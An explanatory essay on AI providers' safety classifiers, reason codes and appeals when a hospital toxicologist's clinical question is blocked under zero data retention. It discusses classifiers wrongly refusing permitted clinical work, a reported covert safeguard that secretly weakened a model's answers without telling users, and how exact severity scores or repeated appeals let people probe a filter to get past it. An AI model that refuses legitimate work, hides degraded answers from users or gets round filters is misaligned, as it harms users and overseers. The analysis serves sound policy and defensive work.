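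Keeping the prompt does not help everyone who appeals. A user who was planning a poisoning would be worse off if a reviewer could read the request, which is part of the reason for keeping it. An honest user may also have phrased a question badly or included details about a patient that no outsider should see. The hospital has to choose a retention arrangement before it knows whether it will ever need to defend itself.

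Storing the text with the customer avoids some of this exposure. The hospital can keep the prompts for its own defence and decide later whether to show them to anyone. But the provider has no copy to compare them with, so it may suspect that the hospital edited the log before handing it over.

### Where customer custody leaves the end user

EFS and Private Safety Processing give the hospital, as the customer, new powers, but the toxicologist may get none of them. The alert goes to the hospital's security team, and the hospital's access rules determine whether she can see the log of her own conversation. If the provider is OpenAI, the hospital also decides whether to share the text for an appeal.

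As long as the whole hospital might lose access, its interests are similar to hers, but they can diverge quickly. The easiest way to stop the warnings may be to bar her from the assistant, and a manager could do that based on an alert that contains none of her words. If she complained to the provider, its staff could not read her prompt. The hospital might also have a good reason to withhold the log, because the log contains a patient's records.

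The more organisations there are between a user and the model, the harder it is for the user to tell who holds a blocked prompt. Anthropic allows certain products built on Claude to offer the temporary ZDR arrangement to their own business customers. A nurse might use software that her hospital bought from a medical-records company, and that software might reach Claude through Amazon. If a prompt of hers were blocked, she would have to work out which of the four organisations had the text and which had made the decision, and she might have a direct relationship only with the hospital.

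Someone with a personal Claude subscription has one advantage over the nurse. Anthropic deals with that person directly and retains their conversations, so the company that made the decision also has the evidence, though the user still needs a reviewer who will look at it.

A hospital could fix much of this with its own rules. It could tell staff when an alert concerns them, let them read the relevant log, and have someone outside the security team decide whether to appeal on their behalf. Otherwise the toxicologist depends on an employer that may find it easier to accept the block than to appeal it.

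The table compares the arrangements as they stood in early December 2026. It leaves out text that a provider must keep by law.

| Arrangement | Where the text goes | What automated review reads | What the provider's staff see | Who receives the alert | What is left for an appeal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary ZDR | To the provider, which discards it after responding; Anthropic may keep flagged sessions | Each request separately | A safety signal; possibly flagged text at Anthropic | The provider; the customer sees a refusal or warning | The signal and any logs the customer kept |
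| Anthropic's 30-day retention (direct customers) | To Anthropic, for 30 days, or up to two years if flagged | Many requests together | Nothing by default; approved reviewers can open flagged text | Anthropic; the customer may get a warning | The full text, if Anthropic agrees to review it in time |
| Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (public beta, fully automated review) | To the customer's own cloud storage | A rolling window of traffic | No prompts or answers | The customer | The customer's logs and a Safety Case without the text |
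| Private Safety Processing (last known to be in testing) | To the customer's infrastructure; a version with encrypted storage at OpenAI is in development | Related interactions together | Category and severity | The customer gets the full alert, OpenAI the limited signal | The customer's records, which it may choose to share |
| Retention on Amazon Bedrock (without EFS) | To Amazon's environment, for 30 days with Covered Models | Depends on Amazon's terms | Depends on Amazon's terms; the text stays out of Anthropic's storage | Depends on Amazon's terms | Text held by Amazon, under a rule written by Anthropic |

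## What reason codes tell a blocked user

Before the hospital can defend its toxicologist, it has to find out what the provider objected to. The first thing it can check is the reason code, a standard label for the rule or category behind a block. Anthropic, Microsoft and Google all return such codes, but users usually learn little from them beyond the general subject of the problem.

### How a block produces a code

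A safety classifier typically produces scores, and the provider's software turns them into a label. Google's *Safety and content filters* describes this process for Gemini, Google's family of AI models. The filters score a text for hate speech, harassment, sexual content and dangerous content. If a score reaches the threshold for its category, the software blocks the text and returns a label.

The reply goes to the customer's software, whose developers decide how much of it the end user sees. A hospital's assistant might show the toxicologist the category, or only a message that something went wrong.

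### The Claude API's refusal object

When a classifier stops a request to Claude, the API still returns HTTP status 200, the web's standard code for success. Anthropic warns developers that monitoring based on error rates will therefore miss refusals. Batch jobs also mark refused items as "succeeded". The hospital's technical staff could see no errors while doctors were hitting blocks every day.

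The reply contains these fields:

- `stop_reason` gives the reason the model stopped. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* lists seven values, such as `end_turn` for a finished answer and `max_tokens` for one that reached its length limit. After a classifier block the value is `refusal`.
- `stop_details` holds the particulars of a refusal and is empty in every other case.
- `category`, inside `stop_details`, gives the policy area. The values are `cyber`, `bio`, `frontier_llm` (help with building competing AI models), `reasoning_extraction` (attempts to make the model reproduce its internal reasoning) and `general_harms` (everything else in the usage policy).
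- `explanation`, also inside `stop_details`, is a sentence for people to read. Anthropic's example for the first category is "This request was declined because it could enable cyber harm." Developers should display the sentence but not build software that depends on it, because the wording can change.

The category can also be null, which means the refusal fits none of the named areas. The explanation is then null too, and the user learns only that the provider refused. Anthropic describes this as a permanent feature of the format, so developers should not expect a reason later.

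The explanation has already changed once. On the day Fable 5 came out, *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) showed a longer sentence, according to which the request had triggered restrictions on "violative cyber content". The current sentence refers only to possible harm. That is an improvement for a hospital defending its account, because the old wording amounted to an accusation.

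If the customer has set up a fallback, the reply includes the name of the model that answered and a marker with the category of the original refusal. For about an hour afterwards, Anthropic may send turns of the same conversation straight to the weaker fallback model. Those turns carry no marker because no classifier blocked them, so a developer has to check the model name or the usage record to notice the switch.

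### Azure OpenAI and Gemini

Azure OpenAI, Microsoft's cloud service for OpenAI's models, returns an HTTP 400 error when its filter blocks a prompt. When the filter blocks an answer, the service returns a response with `finish_reason` set to `content_filter`, according to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*. A customer can therefore tell whether the filter blocked the prompt or the answer.

Azure also gives more detail about the category. Microsoft's *Guardrail annotations (classic)* lists a severity (safe, low, medium or high) for each of hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, and a true-or-false value for whether the filter acted on it. Separate fields cover attempts to trick the model. If a customer's own list of banned terms caused the block, the error includes the list's name, as an example on Microsoft's community site shows. If the filter fails to run on an answer, Azure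 delivers the answer unfiltered, and the customer can find out that this happened.

Google reports blocks in two formats. In the version for individual developers, described in Google's *Safety settings*, a block produces an HTTP 400 error with one of four codes: `safety`, `jailbreak`, `prohibited_content` or `blocklist`. The `safety` code can refer to the prompt or the answer, and the standard message mentions only "harmful content". On Google Cloud, the codes for a blocked prompt include `OTHER` and `BLOCKED_REASON_UNSPECIFIED`.

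For blocked answers, however, Google Cloud gives the most detail. Its sample reply includes a probability of 0.95422274 that the text was dangerous content and a severity of 0.43398145. Customers can adjust the filters that produce these scores, and the filters are off by default on recent models, so Google has less reason to keep the scores secret than it would with a filter against biological weapons.

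| | Claude API | Azure OpenAI | Gemini, developer version | Gemini on Google Cloud |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Form of a blocked prompt | Normal reply with `refusal` | Error 400 | Error 400 | Reply with a `blockReason` |
| Labels | Five categories, or null | Four harm categories, plus attack detection and the customer's own lists | Four codes | Prohibited content, other, or unspecified |
| Degree | None | Four severity levels per category | None in the error | Probability and severity, for blocked answers |
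| Prompt or answer? | No field for it | Yes | Not for `safety` | Yes |

None of these formats has a field for the rule's version. On Google Cloud, a customer can at least infer an adjustable filter's version from the model version, because Google doesn't change the filter after releasing the model.

### Two customers who could not find the trigger

Even a customer who has the prompt, the category and the severity may not be able to work out what went wrong. *Azure OpenAI API* (Bell, 2026), a post on Microsoft's support forum, describes a startup that handles sensitive material and had set its filter to block only high-risk content. In late April, Azure blocked one of the startup's prompts under a single category.

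Bell's team read the prompt and found nothing that looked high-risk. They then removed everything that anyone might misconstrue, including some passages they thought were unlikely to be misread, and Azure blocked the prompt again. The company applied for permission to modify the filters. Microsoft rejected the application with the one-word reason "Unmanaged", which refers to a class of customer account, and said it was not accepting applications to become a managed customer. Bell wrote the only answer in the thread.

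In *Azure OpenAI API*, a separate thread on the same forum, a developer posting as dw-eastwind (2026) described a problem closer to the toxicologist's. The developer was building a system that prepares price quotations for industrial safety equipment. A user searched for a detection tube, a standard instrument that measures low concentrations of gas in workplaces. Azure blocked the search because it rated one category, to do with physical harm, as medium, though it rated every other category safe. The developer guessed that the filter had reacted to the name of a chemical in the product's name, but could not confirm it.

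Both accounts come from the customers themselves, and neither customer published the full prompt, so the blocks may have been more justified than the customers thought. But both had the evidence that a customer under zero data retention (ZDR) is supposed to rely on, and they still had to guess why they were blocked.

### How much a category can carry

Information theory puts a ceiling on what anyone can learn from a code. A bit is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. If a code can take k values, and the value numbered i turns up with probability pᵢ, the average information in the code is

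H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ ≤ log₂ k

The two sides are equal only when all k values are equally likely. A code with four categories gives at most log₂ 4 = 2 bits. Anthropic's five categories and the null value make six possibilities, which give at most about 2.6 bits.

In practice the figure is lower, because some values are much more common than others. Suppose 97 of every 100 blocks at a hospital carry the label `bio` and three other labels appear once each. The toxicologist could then have guessed the label before she read it, and the code gives about 0.24 bits of information on average.

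Reason codes can carry more information if they include severity levels. Microsoft grades each of four categories at four levels, which allows 4⁴ = 256 combinations, so a code can carry up to 8 bits. But Bell's startup had set Azure to block only high-risk content, so it already knew that the category responsible would be rated high.

For comparison, a 200-word prompt contains 20,100 possible unbroken passages, from single words to the whole text. Identifying one of them takes up to 14.3 bits, far more than two. A written explanation could supply the missing information, but not if its wording depends only on the category. Anthropic's published example just restates the category in words.

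### The rule without the facts

A user who is given only a category learns which rule the provider applied, but not which facts supposedly triggered it. A parking ticket would have the same problem if it cited a section of the traffic code but omitted the street and the time, because the driver could look up the section but wouldn't know what to dispute.

The missing facts include which words triggered the block, how the classifier interpreted them, and where they came from. The source of the words is easy to overlook, and the toxicologist could spend an hour rewording her question when the trigger was in the patient's chart.

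According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, Opus 5.5 passes dual-use questions in toxicology to the older Opus 5, but users can still ask Opus 5.5 about symptoms and lab results. If a doctor's question about a poisoned patient is passed to Opus 5 with the label `bio`, the doctor cannot tell whether the classifier rightly treated it as toxicology, misread it, or caught it in the safety margin, and an appeal would need a different argument in each case.

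Anthropic also says its work on these safeguards includes taking account of "account trust signals", which it does not describe. If these signals affect individual decisions, the safeguards could allow a question from one account and block the same question from another, and no field in the refusal object would show the user that this had happened.

### Useful reasons and evasion

Providers have an incentive to keep reason codes vague, because attackers can use a filter's replies to learn what gets past it. The provider often cannot tell a toxicologist from someone planning a poisoning when it sends the reply, so it reveals the same information to both.

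A provider can tell users most of what they need for an appeal without giving them much help in evading the classifier. A user who appeals mainly needs to know which rule the provider applied, which decision to cite, and where to send the complaint. These details are of little use to someone trying to rewrite a prompt to avoid the block, who needs to know which words caused it. Those words would also help a great deal in an appeal claiming that the classifier misread the facts. The provider could show them to a reviewer instead of the user, if someone still has the text.

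### The hidden safeguard on Fable 5

In June 2026 Anthropic tried the opposite approach and gave some users no reason at all. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that a paragraph in the model's 319-page system card, Anthropic's safety disclosure document, described a safeguard against requests to help develop frontier AI models. The model would still answer such requests, but Anthropic would limit its effectiveness in a way that was "not visible to the user".

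Blocks in biology and cybersecurity already came with a notice. The hidden safeguard produced no refusals, so a developer could not have found it by logging every refusal. The guide that Bricken and colleagues published on launch day listed three categories, none of which was frontier AI development.

Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic, but people likely to make the affected requests still objected. Nathan Lambert, who builds open AI models, called the loss of access "appalling" and criticised its secrecy. Behnam Neyshabur, who used to work at Anthropic, complained that the model would get worse at helping researchers with the AI part of their work on cancer or Alzheimer's disease.

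Anthropic reversed the policy within about a day. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's statement from its developer account on Twitter. Anthropic wrote that visible safeguards "can be probed, so they have to be robust", which takes time. It had chosen an invisible safeguard because it could target one more narrowly, release the model sooner and cause very few false positives. It now called this "the wrong tradeoff" and said users should be able to see which safeguards apply to them and why.

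The visible fallback would go to Opus 4.8, and API customers would receive a reason for each refusal, as Fortune also reported. The company told Goldman that users might see more false positives while it refined its classifiers.

Anthropic's original argument has some force. A filter is harder to work around when users cannot tell that it has acted, so the provider can make it narrower. A visible filter may have to be broader, and would then catch more honest users. But nobody outside the company could have checked the claim about false positives, because people who do not know they received a weakened answer cannot report it as a mistake or appeal it.

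The drawback of visibility may also have been temporary. By September 2026, Anthropic listed frontier AI development as one of three categories in which it measures few false positives, though its documentation gives no rates. Users also benefit from the new code, `frontier_llm`, because Anthropic defines it by reference to its commercial terms, which restrict the use of Claude to build competing models. A researcher who gets this label knows that the block protects Anthropic's business, though it may also improve safety, and can argue accordingly.

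### What research on reasons has found

Most of the evidence on how people respond to reasons comes from social media. In *Did You Suspect the Post Would be Removed?* (2019), Jhaver, Appling and colleagues surveyed 907 Reddit users a few hours after moderators had removed one of their posts. Thirty-seven per cent did not understand why, and only 18 per cent accepted that the removal was appropriate. Users who had received an explanation were more likely to consider the removal fair and to post again. This might be because they liked being treated politely, but even that would matter to a provider that wants to keep its customers.

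*Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?* (Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert, 2019) examined users' behaviour rather than their opinions. It sorted the removal explanations in a sample of 32 million Reddit posts by topic and linked them to what the users did next. The explanations often taught users the community's norms. Other users can benefit too. *Bystanders of Online Moderation* (Jhaver, Rathi and Saha, 2023) studied two large Reddit communities and found that people who saw explanations addressed to others went on to post more. The two colleagues who later ran into the same block as the toxicologist might have saved some time if they had seen the reason for hers.

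Longer and more elaborate moderation messages on Reddit were associated with more repeat violations. *Who, Why, and How* (Zhou, Young and colleagues, 2026) examined 11.8 million moderation events there from 2021 to 2025 and found this link almost five times as strong for harmful or illegal content as for problems with accounts. Explanations with explicit reasoning did help with formatting mistakes, where the rule is clear and the user can fix the problem. Users also complied more when the message came from a bot than when it came from a human moderator or a team account.

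The study is observational, so the messages may not have caused the behaviour. Zhou and colleagues also count users as compliant if they keep posting and moderators rarely act against them again, a definition that would include someone who used the explanation to avoid detection. They note that it is unclear whether the gains in earlier research came from people following the rules or getting round them. This hardly matters for a cookery forum, but a provider that blocks questions about pathogens needs to know whether users are complying or evading detection.

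The European Union has tested standard reason codes on a very large scale through its Digital Services Act, which requires online platforms to submit a statement of reasons for each moderation decision to a public database. According to *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (2026), each entry has 35 attributes, including a category chosen from 17 values. The category therefore carries at most 4.1 bits of information. Most entries cite a violation of the platform's terms and add nothing more.

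*When Transparency Falls Short* (2026) found that TikTok, Instagram, Facebook and LinkedIn never filled in any of the optional fields, which could have added detail, and that platforms still relied heavily on a generic category. *A Year of the DSA Transparency Database* (2025) found the same problem, along with duplicate entries and records of platforms moderating content before it was published. The notices users receive may be more specific than these entries, which must not contain personal data.

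Some of the entries are also hard to believe. In a study of 439 million entries, AlgoSoc's *Content moderation and platform observability in the Digital Services Act* (2024) found that X reported only manual moderation, although X stated in its transparency reports that it used automated tools. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (2026) cites research that found contradictions between the standard fields and the free text beside them. An AI provider with a similar format would probably behave similarly unless it had to fill in every field, could not choose "other", and expected someone to check the entries.

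### A better code for the toxicologist

A more useful code would give the hospital enough information to prepare an appeal without telling anyone how to get a dangerous question past the classifier. The table shows a possible code for the toxicologist's first block, with invented values.

| Field | Example | Use in an appeal | Help to an attacker |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rule and version | Biology rules, August 2026, toxicology section; clinical exemption not applied | Identifies the text to argue about | Little, if the rules are public |
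| Stage of the block | Single-request check, before any answer | Separates one flagged request from a suspected pattern | Little |
| Input or output | Input, typed message | Shows which record to look for, and rules out the patient's chart | Some |
| Severity | High, on a three-step scale | Lets the hospital dispute how the flag counts towards suspension | Most, especially as an exact score |
| Classifier version | Reference number that only the provider and a reviewer can interpret | Lets a reviewer examine the right classifier | Some, if it shows when the defences changed |
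| Request identifier | Random number | Matches the decision to the hospital's own log | None |
| Appeal route | Named team, reply within three days | Tells the hospital where to send its evidence | None |

The first field would help the hospital most. Once the hospital knows the provider considered and rejected the clinical exemption, it can explain why the exemption covers a question about a patient who has already swallowed the drugs. With only the label `bio`, it would have to argue against every possible reading of the rules.

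Suppose the provider has 40 rules, three stages, four possible sources of the text and three levels of severity. That makes 1,440 combinations, or about 10.5 bits of information. The other fields refer to records and people and add no information about what the user wrote.

A more detailed code also reveals more about the user's question, and a provider that deletes the prompt under ZDR may still keep the code. The provider could avoid this by sending the full code to the hospital and keeping only the category and severity, much as OpenAI plans to do with alerts in Private Safety Processing.

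Severity is the field most useful to an attacker because it can change with the wording of a request. An exact score would show whether a small edit had brought the text closer to passing, while three broad levels would hide most small changes in the score. Revealing the source of the text and the classifier version is less risky. The provider can reduce that risk further by giving the source only as "typed message" or "attachment" and the version as a reference number that outsiders cannot interpret.

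Delaying some of the details would reduce any remaining risk. The provider could send the rule, the request identifier and the appeal route immediately, and release the severity and the classifier reference a day later or with any warning, whichever came first. Anyone testing the filter would then have to wait a day for each useful result. A much longer delay would harm honest customers, since OpenAI, for example, usually allows only seven days before it ends an organisation's access.

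The delay would do the toxicologist little harm. While her patient waits, she needs to know that the question fell under the toxicology rule and whether another model will answer it. The severity starts to matter two weeks later, when someone at the hospital has to reply to the provider's warning.

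## Appealing by showing the prompt to a reviewer

If the hospital kept logs, it can show a reviewer what the toxicologist typed. OpenAI allows customers of Private Safety Processing to do this.

Ordinary support channels are a poor place to send the prompt. OpenAI asks users who dispute cybersecurity blocks for redacted descriptions and tells them not to send confidential third-party data unless it instructs them to through an approved support path. People who appeal a warning or an account closure give OpenAI their account identifiers and explain why they think it made a mistake. A hospital that wants someone to read its prompts should therefore agree on a secure route and terms of use before sending anything.

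### What the reviewer needs to see

The classifier may have judged much more than the toxicologist's last message. To repeat its work, a reviewer needs:

- the request exactly as the hospital's software sent it, including any standing instructions its developers had added;
- earlier turns of the conversation that the software sent along with it;
- attached files, search results and stored memory;
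- the model's answer, if the classifier objected to the answer and not the question.

The model's answer is the hardest item to supply. If the provider withheld it, the hospital never received a copy, and under zero data retention (ZDR) the provider has discarded its own. Resubmitting the prompt will not recover the answer, because the model's output is partly random.

A fragment of a conversation can make a request look worse or better than it was. On its own, the toxicologist's question about lethal doses could look like a poisoner's, but the previous turn, in which she described the patient, explains why she asked. A customer with something to hide could submit a harmless-looking last turn and leave out the earlier one that made it sinister.

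The choice of which conversations to show matters even more in an appeal against an account action, because the provider suspects a pattern. The hospital would pick its most reassuring conversations. It would be better for the reviewer to choose, for example by asking for everything the three doctors sent within an hour of each flag. But that request would also bring in the records of patients unconnected to the dispute.

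### Whether consent is free

Under the GDPR, consent is valid only if a person gives it freely, and according to the law's preamble, they must be able to refuse without suffering for it. A hospital that will lose its assistant within a week unless it hands over its prompts has little freedom to refuse.

The hospital's agreement still has value, even if it was given under pressure. The GDPR's rule protects individuals, while the hospital is an organisation that has lawyers and regularly makes hard commercial choices. But the provider created the pressure by making the decision under appeal, and it can reduce that pressure by offering a form of review that doesn't need the text, promising to use any text it receives only for the appeal, and deleting that text by a fixed date. Without that promise, an honest customer might stay silent for fear that the reviewer would search the conversations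 for unrelated violations.

The toxicologist has less freedom than the hospital. European data protection authorities doubt that employees can usually give their employers free consent, because refusing may damage their position at work. If her manager asks whether the hospital may send her conversations to an outside reviewer, her "yes" is weak evidence that she consented freely.

### Who may agree to disclosure

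The patient's position is different because the prompt contains his private information and he may be unconscious. He would also gain little from the appeal, since the doctors have already had to treat him without the assistant's answer.

The hospital will probably need a legal basis other than his consent. The GDPR permits the use of health data where a legal claim requires it, and its preamble extends this to out-of-court procedures. It is debatable whether a provider's internal appeal counts as one. In the United States, HIPAA can allow a hospital to share patient information with a contractor that has signed a privacy agreement, but the hospital generally must share only the minimum necessary for its purpose.

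A law firm needs its client's permission to show a reviewer a prompt that contains privileged documents, because legal privilege belongs to the client. In American courts, showing a privileged document to an outsider can also destroy the privilege, so a firm that regains access to the model this way could weaken its client's lawsuit.

The hospital and the toxicologist may also disagree about disclosing the log. She may want it disclosed to clear her name while the hospital wants to protect the patient. Or the hospital may want to disclose it while she objects, perhaps because the conversation shows her getting a dose wrong. The hospital is legally responsible for the records, so it should decide what to disclose, but she should see what it plans to send, add her own account, and learn the result. If the hospital refuses to send anything, she should still be able to ask for an internal review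 by someone authorized to read the log.

### What redaction removes

Redaction seems to protect the patient while still allowing an appeal. The table shows redaction applied to an invented version of the toxicologist's prompt.

| In the hospital's log | After redaction | Effect on the appeal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Edith Marlow, born 4 March 1941, record 558213 | "Patient, 85" | None |
| Brought in at 02:10 from Larch House | "Brought in by ambulance" | The reviewer can no longer match the prompt to an admission record |
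| Swallowed the tablets at about 01:15 | "Swallowed the tablets about an hour ago" | None, because the text still shows that the poisoning has already happened |
| 48 kg, failing kidneys, pulse 41 | Unchanged | Removing these would take out the details that most suggest a hospital ward |
| The list of medicines | Unchanged | The reviewer cannot judge the question without it |
| Which of these are lethal together, at what doses, and how quickly? | Unchanged | The classifier probably reacted to this sentence |

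This version still supports the hospital's argument that the provider should have applied its clinical exemption. It also meets much of one of HIPAA's standards for removing identities, which requires removing 18 kinds of identifier, including names, record numbers and any date about the patient more exact than a year. Medical details can stay if the hospital doesn't know that they could identify someone. A rare combination of medicines might identify the patient if, for instance, a local newspaper had reported the poisoning.

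A more cautious privacy officer might remove everything about the patient, leaving only the list of medicines and the question about lethal doses. The redacted prompt would look more dangerous than the original, because facts that identify a patient often also show that the doctor had a good reason to ask.

Redaction can also hide the cause of the block. If the classifier reacted to something in the patient's notes, a reviewer who reads the prompt without those notes will look for the mistake elsewhere. The reviewer also has to trust that the hospital removed only private details. The hospital could mark each gap with the type and length of the missing text, or let the reviewer read the full prompt at the hospital.

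Even the complete prompt cannot prove that the patient exists, because someone planning a poisoning could invent an elderly woman with a slow pulse. To rule this out, the reviewer would need evidence from outside the conversation, such as the admission record or the poisons centre's note of the toxicologist's call.

### Choosing the reviewer

The provider's staff are the obvious reviewers because they know the rule and can remove the flag. But they would be judging their own employer's system, and many of them will never have treated a poisoning. The hospital would also have to give them patient records, even though it chose ZDR to keep the provider out of those records.

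If the hospital's own staff do the review, no one outside the hospital has to see the prompt, and a pharmacist there would recognise a question about treatment. But the pharmacist works for the party that wants the flag removed, so the provider would have good reason to treat the finding as one-sided evidence. The pharmacist also may not know how the provider interprets its rules, and cannot change the provider's records.

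An independent body bound to secrecy could solve much of this. The provider would give it the full rules, and the hospital would give it the prompt. It would return only a decision and short reasons. Judges do something similar when they read disputed documents in private to decide whether one side may withhold them. The body would need its own toxicologists and security specialists and would have to reply within days.

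Such a body would be expensive, and its independence would depend on who paid and appointed it. It would be one more organisation that could leak the text. If it served many companies, it would hold some of their most sensitive conversations in one place and become a target for thieves, so it should delete each file soon after deciding the appeal.

An automated reviewer that keeps nothing would expose the text least, provided it actually deleted everything. It could run a larger and slower model than the original classifier, read the whole conversation instead of one request, and answer while the toxicologist was still with her patient. But if the provider built both systems, they might make the same mistakes. An attacker could also submit repeated appeals to learn which excuses worked, so the provider would have to limit the number of attempts. If the reviewer was also wrong, the hospital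 would have a second unexplained decision and no record of how the system had reached it.

Automated review therefore suits single blocks, where speed matters most and a mistake does relatively little harm. When a whole hospital could lose access, the independent body is worth the expense and delay, because the hospital and the provider both have too much at stake to judge the case impartially.

### When the hospital reviews its own doctor

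When a hospital reviews a flag against the toxicologist, it is judging her while also defending itself against the provider. It might clear her too readily to protect its access, or blame her too readily because barring her could end the dispute.

Contract terms can make the review focus more on blame. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* sets out the terms for organisations that want fewer restrictions on biology. Each customer must name a person responsible for monitoring insider threats and overseeing access to the programme, and must notify OpenAI within 24 hours of any suspected misuse. It must also cover OpenAI's liability to third parties if someone uses the access in breach of the terms, unless it is a government body that the law prevents from agreeing to this.

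Suppose the hospital had signed these terms and the named person was reviewing the toxicologist's questions. Clearing her would put the hospital at risk if she later turned out to be dangerous. Reporting her within 24 hours would satisfy the contract even if she was innocent, and she would suffer most of the harm from the mistake. The terms also call for ways to report misconduct, including anonymously, which help her accusers more than her.

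The customers who shaped Enterprise Frontier Safeguards may not have worried much about this. Anthropic took feedback from security, product, compliance and delivery teams, who would usually run such a review, not face one. Help Net Security points out that these customers were a self-selected group of large buyers. A large bank can give the review to a separate department, but in a small clinic the person who receives the alert might also be the doctor's manager.

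The hospital can reduce the conflict by having a clinician from another department decide whether the question was legitimate, while the security team decides only whether someone had stolen the account. The toxicologist should have a chance to reply before the hospital reports her, unless waiting would create a real danger.

### Verification as an alternative

In a verification programme, people prove who they are and describe their work in advance, so the provider can block fewer of their requests. The provider then has less need to examine individual prompts, although it may still want to monitor them.

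Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) offers three levels of access: Defense, Red Team and Specialized. Applicants describe their security work, confirm that they have the required security controls and provide details that Anthropic can verify. Anthropic aims to decide or ask for more information within seven business days. Independent researchers and people who hunt for software flaws can apply as individuals if they have a paid plan, but only for Defense Access. Anthropic works with the US government to review every organisation that applies for Specialized Access.

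Anthropic may turn away organisations whose main business is not defence against cyberattacks, or whose identity it cannot confirm. It also considers whether someone could compel an organisation to hand over its access, and it is more cautious about those that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. Companies cannot yet use the programme in products for their customers, though they can apply to use it in services their own staff carry out.

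Anthropic's biology programme is newer. According to Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists*, biology and chemistry researchers were still limited to Opus-class models in August 2026 while the company worked with the US government on an access programme. Its Life Sciences Verification Program now gives professionals in the field access to Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with safeguards that Anthropic describes as more permissive for biology. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists this programme and the cyber one as the routes to the company's most capable model in both fields, which is available only to vetted organisations.

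Daybreak Blue, the lower tier of OpenAI's Daybreak cybersecurity programme, reduces refusals for defensive work such as analysing malware. Individuals need to be adults with a paid plan and a physical security key, and to pass an identity check. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that this check includes government identification. Daybreak Red covers more aggressive work, such as authorised attempts to break into a system, and only businesses can apply for it. Blue users generally get standard safeguards on the newest models, including GPT-6.2 Astra, so an individual researcher may pass every check and still meet the same blocks on them.

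For biology, OpenAI loosens the restrictions on its general models for vetted organisations and has a separate family of models for life-science research. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*, companies and institutions with business agreements can apply for the separate models, as can laboratories at American universities. A university laboratory elsewhere would need its institution to have such an agreement.

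| Programme | Who can apply | Who is left out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, cybersecurity | Organisations; individuals for Defense Access only | Organisations that Anthropic cannot verify or considers too risky; companies building products for customers |
| Anthropic, life sciences | Life-science professionals; vetted organisations for Mythos 5.2 | The general public |
| OpenAI Daybreak Blue | Adults who pass the checks; organisations; governments | Under-18s and people in unsupported regions |
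| OpenAI Daybreak Red | Businesses | Individuals, with rare exceptions |
| OpenAI, biology on general models | Organisations whose research fits their mission | Individuals |
| OpenAI GPT-Rosalind | Organisations with business agreements; US university laboratories | Individuals; foreign university laboratories without an agreement |

The toxicologist's hospital might benefit from a programme like OpenAI's for biology, because OpenAI includes clinical and public-health work among the approved uses. A successful application could prevent more blocks than a series of appeals, and no outsider would have to read a patient's notes to approve it. But someone with authority to represent the hospital would have to apply, so the toxicologist could not do this alone.

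Customers give up some privacy to be verified, and some must still let the provider retain and review their data. Anthropic's cyber programme requires data retention and human review of automated flags by default, although organisations already exempt from retention for its strongest models can keep their exemption for now. OpenAI handles zero data retention (ZDR) separately from Daybreak. It requires Private Safety Processing for projects that use its GPT-6 Cyber model under ZDR, which suggests that Private Safety Processing has moved beyond its first tests.

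Providers also make mistakes when verifying users. OpenAI found a technical fault in its verification process, removed access from the affected Daybreak Blue accounts and apologised. It invited the users to apply again but did not guarantee approval. OpenAI says its support staff cannot override a verification decision or give details of the checks behind it. Some applicants can try again, but a person the system wrongly rejects gets less explanation than a blocked user who receives a reason code.

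Approved users can still be blocked. OpenAI warns Daybreak users that it may stop requests that look offensive or too ambiguous, and a verified employee can misuse the model or have their password stolen. If the provider flagged a doctor's request from a verified hospital, the hospital's verification would make an innocent explanation more likely, but a reviewer would still need the prompt to find out what the doctor had asked.

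### Whether the text is genuine

Suppose the hospital overcomes all these obstacles and shows the full prompt to a competent, independent reviewer. If the provider kept nothing, the reviewer still cannot tell whether this is the text the classifier blocked. The hospital controls the log and could have changed "how would I give" to "she has taken" before sending it.

Probability theory shows how much this weakens the evidence. The reviewer starts with some odds that the hospital is honest and updates them when it produces a harmless prompt:

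new odds = old odds × P(harmless prompt | honest) ÷ P(harmless prompt | dishonest)

Suppose the reviewer initially puts the odds that the hospital is honest at 9 to 1, and an honest hospital could always produce a harmless prompt. If a dishonest hospital could produce a convincing forgery half the time, seeing a harmless prompt raises the odds to 18 to 1. If it could always do so, the odds stay at 9 to 1, and the reviewer has read a patient's records without learning anything about the hospital's honesty.

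The provider can make forgery harder by checking the submitted prompt against the records it still has. The time and request identifier should match the hospital's log. Providers usually charge by the token, a word or piece of a word, so billing records may also show how long the original request was. A clumsy edit would change the length, but a careful forger could add or remove a few words to restore it. Legitimate redaction also changes the length, so the length check works only on the full text.

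The reviewer could also ask the provider to run the submitted text through the same version of the classifier. If the classifier does not block the text, the hospital may have altered it or left out an attachment or an earlier turn. If the classifier does block it, the text is a possible match, but a forger with access to the model could get the same result by trying harmless-looking prompts until one was blocked.

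A copy held by someone else would be better evidence. If a cloud company stores a copy of the prompt that the hospital cannot edit, the reviewer can compare it with the hospital's version. Without such a copy, an honest hospital can disprove an accusation that it tampered with its log only if its software or the provider made a cryptographic commitment at the time of the block. A commitment is a short value that fixes the text without revealing it.

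## Records that fix what was blocked without revealing it

To check whether the hospital's log is genuine, a reviewer needs proof of what the classifier processed. Under zero data retention (ZDR), the provider has to supply that proof without keeping the prompt. Facebook solved a similar problem for encrypted messages about ten years ago, using cryptography that an AI provider could also use.

### Why a plain hash fails

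A hash function turns a text of any length into a short fingerprint called a hash. SHA-256, a common choice, produces a 32-byte hash. The same text always gives the same hash, and changing a single letter gives a completely different one. The provider could hash the toxicologist's prompt, keep the hash and delete the text. If the hospital later produced its log, a reviewer could hash the logged prompt and compare the two hashes.

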